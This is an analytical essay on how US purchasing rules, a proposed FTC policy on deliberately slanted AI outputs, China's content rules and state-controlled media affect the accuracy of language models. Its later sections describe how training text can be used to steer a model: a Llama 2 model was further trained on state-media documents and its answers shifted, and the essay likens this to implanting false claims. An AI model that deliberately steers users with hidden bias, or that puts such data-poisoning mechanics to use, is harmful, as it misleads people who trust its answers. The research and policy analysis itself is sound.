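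A judge can assess whether a developer took care without deciding whether a claim is true, so the test works even for claims that divide experts. Its weakness is that companies largely set the standard themselves, so a developer can meet it while neglecting a problem that every other developer also neglects. Goldman observes that OpenAI, as the dominant company, will probably always meet an industry standard that it helped to create, while smaller competitors may not.

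Comparative tests of models could make the standard less circular. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have achieved. A future plaintiff could show that some leading models make up an answer far less often than others when they lack the right one. That argument would be close to Evans and colleagues' idea of negligence, which compares a system's statements with those of other systems. A court would still have to decide how much usefulness a company may reasonably give up for caution.

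To meet a test of care for training data, a developer would have to check the subjects where errors are most dangerous, investigate reported mistakes and keep records of what it changed. China's "effective measures" and the EU's "to the best extent possible" can both be read this way. A company could pass and still end up with false data, like the one that sensibly checked its birthdays against Karsholm's faulty civic database.

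## What happens when governments write disputed truths into AI rules?

When governments write disputed truths into AI rules, developers have to change what they disclose, filter or refuse to answer, but no government has shown that this makes models more accurate. The United States requires "truth-seeking" models for federal agencies and treats certain ideas about race and sex as departures from the truth. China requires both accuracy and "core socialist values". A state can also influence models without any AI rule by controlling the media they are trained on, and the evidence for this is much stronger.

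### What American agencies may buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
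- Ideological neutrality: models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The first principle is close to what Evans and colleagues recommend for uncertain questions, such as the effect of a minimum wage. The principle applies to a model's answers, so a developer could satisfy it with training data full of errors if later training kept those errors out of the answers.

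But the order also settles some disputes in advance. It describes DEI as displacing "the commitment to truth", and its definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Some of these concepts involve factual questions. For example, researchers can test whether employers treat identical applications differently depending on the applicant's name. But whether "systemic racism" is the right term for the result is partly a matter of values, which an order about truthfulness can't settle.

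The order's own examples also mix factual errors with moral judgments. One AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, which is inaccurate if the user wanted a historical picture. Another model responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. That answer is a moral judgment, so no record could show it to be false, even though most people would find it absurd.

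### From principles to paperwork

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, turned the order into instructions on 11 December 2025. The memorandum, M-26-04, is by its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and leaves out the list of suspect concepts. For each new purchase of a language model, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

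1. An acceptable use policy.
2. A model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training process, the known risks and the benchmark scores.
3. Guides or other resources for users.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did during training that affects factual accuracy, what instructions the model receives, which outputs its filters block, and how the model scored on tests of political bias. It can also ask about training outside the United States and changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. The memo advises agencies, "where practicable", to avoid demanding model weights, the parameters of the trained model.

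Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. National security systems are exempt. Models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are also exempt, but agencies should still check them against the principles before using them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Memo M-26-04 sets no minimum score for truthfulness and doesn't require anyone to check the training data. An agency must decide from the documents whether a model complies. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the right answer, but a model that guesses often could qualify under the memo as easily as one that rarely does.

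The two principles can also conflict. In experiments by Fulay and colleagues, reward models trained on uncontroversial facts still tended to lean left. If the same happened in a chatbot, truthful training would produce a model that wasn't neutral, without any developer intending it. The order forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments but separately requires models to be neutral, so it is unclear whether such a model would comply.

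Vendors have a financial reason to take complaints seriously, because an agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model if a violation isn't corrected within a reasonable period. But users are most likely to report answers that offend them. A wrong birthday for a mayor will probably attract fewer complaints than an accurate answer about race, so vendors may work harder to avoid controversy than to correct errors.

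### A theory of deception

Executive Order 14319 applied only to government purchases and recommended hesitancy about regulating AI models in the private market. Executive Order 14365, issued on the same day as the OMB memo, went further by addressing state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, 90 days to publish a statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts, or overrides, such laws.

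The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools that give the best output reasonably achievable with current technology. Some of this is explicit and some implied.
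2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect accuracy, unless the company tells them that the system has other priorities.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other objective, without adequate disclosure, is likely to mislead them.
4. That may violate Section 5 whatever the motive, including a wish to obey state law.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that ordinary hallucinations caused by technical limits do not in themselves raise concerns under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but misleading claims about how often they happen may.

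Suppose a chatbot gives an incorrect birthday for Karsholm's mayor because it learned the date from a faulty newspaper page. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has done nothing wrong. But if the developer supports her campaign and secretly trains the model to understate her age by ten years, it may have deceived its customers. The proposal is therefore closer to a rule about the company's honesty than one about the model's truthfulness, and it wouldn't require developers to correct errors in their training data.

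The case for the proposal depends on consumers' trust in AI outputs. According to Steptoe, the FTC cites an AI developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Users can't inspect how a company trained its model, so they have little chance of noticing a deliberate slant. The FTC gives the example of a company that trains a model "surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. In the FTC's announcement (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers for their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

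The principle is reasonable in less political cases. A shopping assistant that secretly favours companies that pay its developer deceives users, even if every sentence it writes is true. The FTC also lets companies keep any slant they like if they disclose it. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

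The theory should logically apply to any government's ideology. An obvious target would be a Chinese company that offers Americans a chatbot and secretly steers its answers about Chinese politics to comply with Chinese law. The FTC's examples are narrower and concern "historical injustices", equity and the laws of American states.

### What Colorado's law would change

Executive Order 14365 singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as a law that could force models to produce false results. The original act required AI companies to avoid outputs that might cause a disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Colorado repealed those regulations before the FTC published its proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC maintains that the revised act raises similar concerns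 because it may make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products.

Reducing a disparate impact can make a system less accurate, as the objection assumes, but it can also make it more accurate. Suppose a tool predicts which applicants for a flat will pay their rent on time, and 100 people apply from each of two groups. In the first group, 80 would pay on time, and the tool approves exactly those 80. In the second group, it approves 60, all of whom would pay on time. The developer then changes the tool to comply with a state law, and it now approves 80 people from the second group.

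| What was true of the second group | Correct decisions before the change | Correct decisions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 80 would pay, but faulty records confused 20 of them with people who had been evicted | 180 of 200 (90%) | 200 of 200 (100%), if the tool now approves those 20 |
| 60 would pay, and the records were right | 200 of 200 (100%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

In the first case, the state law has led the developer to correct an error in its data, and in the second it has made the tool less accurate. The approval rates are the same in both cases, so a regulator can't use them to tell which has happened. The regulator would have to find out which applicants would have paid, which is difficult because rejected applicants never get the chance to show whether they would.

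Another weakness in the argument for preemption is that companies may be able to comply with both federal and state rules. Steptoe suggests a company could do this by clearly and persistently disclosing that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of users' expectations of accuracy. Arnold & Porter point out that even if the duties don't conflict, the FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of federal law by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully.

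### Objections from left and right

The critics include organisations that usually disagree about regulation. The free-market R Street Institute shares the FTC's concern about differing state laws. In its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Purnell and Thierer cite more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states, and argue that a company can't build fifty versions of one chatbot. But they want Congress to solve this with a national framework. They oppose "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC and think its proposal could create many unforeseen problems.

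*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) disputes that the states are the problem. The privacy group, known as EPIC, counts around 1,400 AI bills introduced so far in 2026, but notes that most AI bills cover narrow uses and that more than 80% of those introduced have failed to pass. Companies will therefore face fewer rules than the number of pending bills suggests. EPIC also argues that only Congress can preempt the state laws, and that Congress has tried and failed to do so.

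Obeying a state law doesn't deceive anyone by itself, so the FTC would have to identify the misleading claim. EPIC's view that obeying a state law can't amount to deception goes a little too far, because a company that changes its product to comply can still mislead customers about what it changed. For example, a food company that replaces a banned ingredient can still print a false label.

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which campaign for free expression and digital rights, argue that the FTC can't identify a "distorted" output by comparing it with a neutral original, because no such original exists. A pretrained model reproduces patterns in text, and developers have to make choices about values and style to turn it into a useful assistant.

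The groups are right about how developers make models, but accuracy can still apply to a model's behaviour as a whole. A tester can ask a model the same thousand factual questions before and after a change and compare the scores. The groups deny this broader kind of accuracy, though they accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. Testing is much less useful for the questions that prompted the FTC's proposal, because people disagree about the correct answers.

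Their constitutional argument is more convincing. They imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological objective must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. Few people would call this ordinary consumer protection. The groups argue that the First Amendment protects AI developers' choices about training and outputs much as it protects newspapers' editorial choices. They also warn that a future FTC with different politics could use the same power to challenge what a model says about climate science, vaccine safety or American history.

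By contrast, they accept that Executive Order 14319 may be lawful for models the government buys, because the government can generally choose which speech to adopt as its own. The FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which receive less constitutional protection than editorial judgments. The courts would have to decide whether a general promise of helpful answers counts as such a claim.

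The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) doubts that companies have made the promise at all. It quotes OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and similar warnings about errors in the terms for Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek, Gab AI and Grok. These warnings would be a good defence against a complaint about hallucinations. They are less relevant to the FTC's theory, because a user can know that a chatbot makes mistakes without knowing that its developer introduced some deliberately.

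ICLE also expects slanted models to lose out to competitors, and mentions that Google quickly revised its chatbot after public criticism of ideologically charged false outputs. The criticism worked because the errors were conspicuous. Competition is a weaker safeguard against subtle slants if, as the FTC believes, users rarely check the answers.

On preemption, ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also obey the FTC Act. It wants the statement substantially revised, with clearer examples of what would count as deceptive.

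The FTC accepted comments until 31 July 2026, and the statement still appears to be a proposal. Even a final version would only be guidance on how the agency reads an existing law, and ICLE thinks courts are unlikely to defer to it much. The proposal could still influence companies before any court rules on it, because a developer deciding how its model should answer a question about race now has to consider that the FTC might call the answer deceptive.

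### Accuracy and core socialist values

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures combines a duty to make output more accurate with a requirement of political loyalty. Providers must uphold core socialist values, and the article bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image.

These duties can conflict, since an accurate report about a corruption scandal could harm the country's image. The article doesn't rank them, though it requires providers to comply with the ban on political content but only to try to be accurate. A provider that wants to pass its assessment therefore has a clear reason to put the political duty first.

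A provider can comply in two ways, which affect truthfulness differently. One is to filter the training data. A keyword filter that removes every page quoting a banned slogan also removes critical reports and official denunciations, along with any facts on those pages. A model trained on the rest may never learn that an event described on the removed pages happened. Its account of the event could then be false but still honest, because it matches what the model learned.

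The other way is to train the finished model to refuse, as GB/T 45654 requires for some questions. Such a model may have learned the facts from foreign websites and still not state them. It would score well on a test that counts only false statements, because a refusal isn't one, but a user who asks about the event learns nothing from the refusal.

An outsider can look for signs of whether a model learned the facts but refuses to state them, or never learned them, by asking related questions or asking in another language. If a model refuses to describe an event but correctly uses its date to solve a different problem, it has evidently learned something about the event. Removing the refusal would then make the model more useful. If the training data lacked the facts, removing the refusal might produce a hallucination instead.

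### How a state can influence models it doesn't regulate

A government can influence a language model without an AI law. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies on how state control of the media affects models through their training data. Five examine this process in China, from the text in a corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

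The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, for five-word sequences that matched text from Chinese state-coordinated media. This includes news that the state scripts or curates, even when other outlets carry it. The study found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

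The gap between 1.64% and 24% matters for any rule based on the corpus as a whole. A model's answer about a political leader depends mainly on the documents that discuss that leader, where the share from state-coordinated media can be almost 15 times as high as in the full corpus. A regulator who sampled 4,000 documents at random would find around 66 from state-coordinated media and might consider that harmless.

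Companies keep their training data secret, and an open corpus doesn't show what is in it. In the second study, researchers therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and checked whether they produced the second half. The models did so 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web text in CulturaX. This suggests that the phrases were in their training data, possibly many times, since models tend to memorise repeated text.

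Waight and colleagues tested whether state-coordinated media changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Meta's open 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on it. They then compared the model's answers about Chinese politics with those of the original. With as few as 6,400 added documents, the further-trained model gave the more pro-government answer of the two nearly 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese. If the documents had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%.

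The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. These languages share tokens with Chinese, so training on Chinese text also changes how the model processes them.

The number of documents is close to the number Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a false claim. As in their experiment, the text came at the end of training, where each document probably has more influence than it would if the documents were scattered through the whole corpus. Llama 2 is also old by current standards.

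The next two studies audited commercial models by asking the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine human annotators compared the answers without knowing each answer's original language, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared in questions from real users and in questions about Russia and North Korea. It was stronger in larger models.

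The last study covered 37 countries with one dominant language. In countries with low media freedom, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the country's own language than in English. In countries with the freest media, the answers differed little, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. People who write in Chinese may hold different views from people who write in English for reasons other than propaganda, and a model trained on both would pick up the difference. The experiment with Llama 2 makes the researchers' explanation more plausible because they controlled the added text, but it doesn't prove that the same process produced the answers of any particular commercial model.

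The studies also measured how favourable the answers were, which is different from how accurate they were. A favourable answer can be true, and state media publish many true statements.

### Making one account look true

Together with the experiments on false claims, these findings suggest how a state can influence a model indirectly. The state has many outlets publish the same account in news reports, speeches and commentary, and it blocks or deletes rival accounts in the same language. Web crawlers collect what remains. Much of it is fluent and formal, so filters for writing quality are unlikely to remove it. The model is then trained on many documents that agree and few that contradict them, which makes coherent errors hardest to distinguish from the truth.

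This process can happen without the state contacting a developer or anyone thinking about language models. It can affect an American company as much as a Chinese one. Waight and colleagues worry that the results will give states and other powerful institutions another reason to control the media.

Accuracy rules are poorly suited to preventing misleading omissions. Suppose Karsholm's town hall owns the only local newspaper, which publishes 50 articles about the mayor's new swimming pool. The articles correctly report its length, opening date and visitor numbers, but none mentions that it cost twice its budget. A model trained on these articles would have 100% accurate data and could answer questions about the pool truthfully, but it would still mislead residents about whether the pool was a good use of public money.

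The FTC's proposal wouldn't help here either, because it applies to companies that deliberately steer their models, and a developer that only trained on the newspaper hasn't done that. M-26-04 is more useful. According to the memo, agencies that ask vendors for evaluation results may need benchmarks that compare performance across languages. Such a comparison could reveal the pattern that Waight and colleagues found.

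### A developer that chose sides openly

Developers can respond by removing state media from the training data, but this requires a political judgment. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, made such a judgment when it filtered Russian state propaganda out of the data for TildeOpen, its open model for European languages. It argued openly for doing so.

A filter like this screens sources or narratives, which is far more practical than checking each sentence. It will also remove true statements, because propaganda contains many of them. It also depends on the developer's view of which governments publish propaganda. A Russian official would presumably call Tilde's choice censorship. Tilde could reply that including the material would also be a choice, one that would give a state with a large media budget more influence on the model than its neighbours.

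Tilde's filtering differs from the conduct that worries the FTC because Tilde is open about it. Users can learn what Tilde decided and choose another model if they disagree. The same filter in a secret corpus might be equally justified, but nobody outside the company could criticise it.

### The same questions for every government

People can easily describe their own government's rules as accuracy and another government's as censorship, so the table uses the same three questions for each case, and for Tilde as a comparison.

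| Case | Who defines the truth? | Can anyone contest the definition? | Did models become more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | The president set the principles, and each agency judges the models it buys | A vendor has time to correct a violation and could presumably dispute the loss of a contract, but the order gives the public no enforceable rights | No before-and-after comparison |
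| FTC proposal | The FTC, when it decides what consumers expect and which outputs depart from it | Yes, through public comments and, if the FTC brings a case, in court | Not applicable to a proposal |
| China's political content duties | The state, through laws and standards | The Interim Measures contain no procedure for defending banned content as true | Unknown, since the required tests don't score factual accuracy |
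| State-controlled media | The government that controls the outlets | Not within those media, though developers can filter them or add other sources | Answers became more favourable in the Llama 2 experiment, which did not measure accuracy |
| TildeOpen | The company | Users can criticise the choice or use another model | No published comparison of versions with and without the filter is known |

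The American and Chinese rules differ greatly in how much opposition they allow. Civil liberties groups and think tanks could tell the FTC that its proposal was unconstitutional, and a court could agree. Yet neither government requires a test of whether its rule works.

Such a test would not be expensive. A government could commission a few thousand questions whose answers both sides of a dispute accept, such as dates, vote counts and the text of laws, and ask the same models these questions before and after their developers comply. It could include questions whose true answers embarrass the government, ask every question in several languages, and publish refusals separately from errors. American agencies can already request much of this from vendors under M-26-04.
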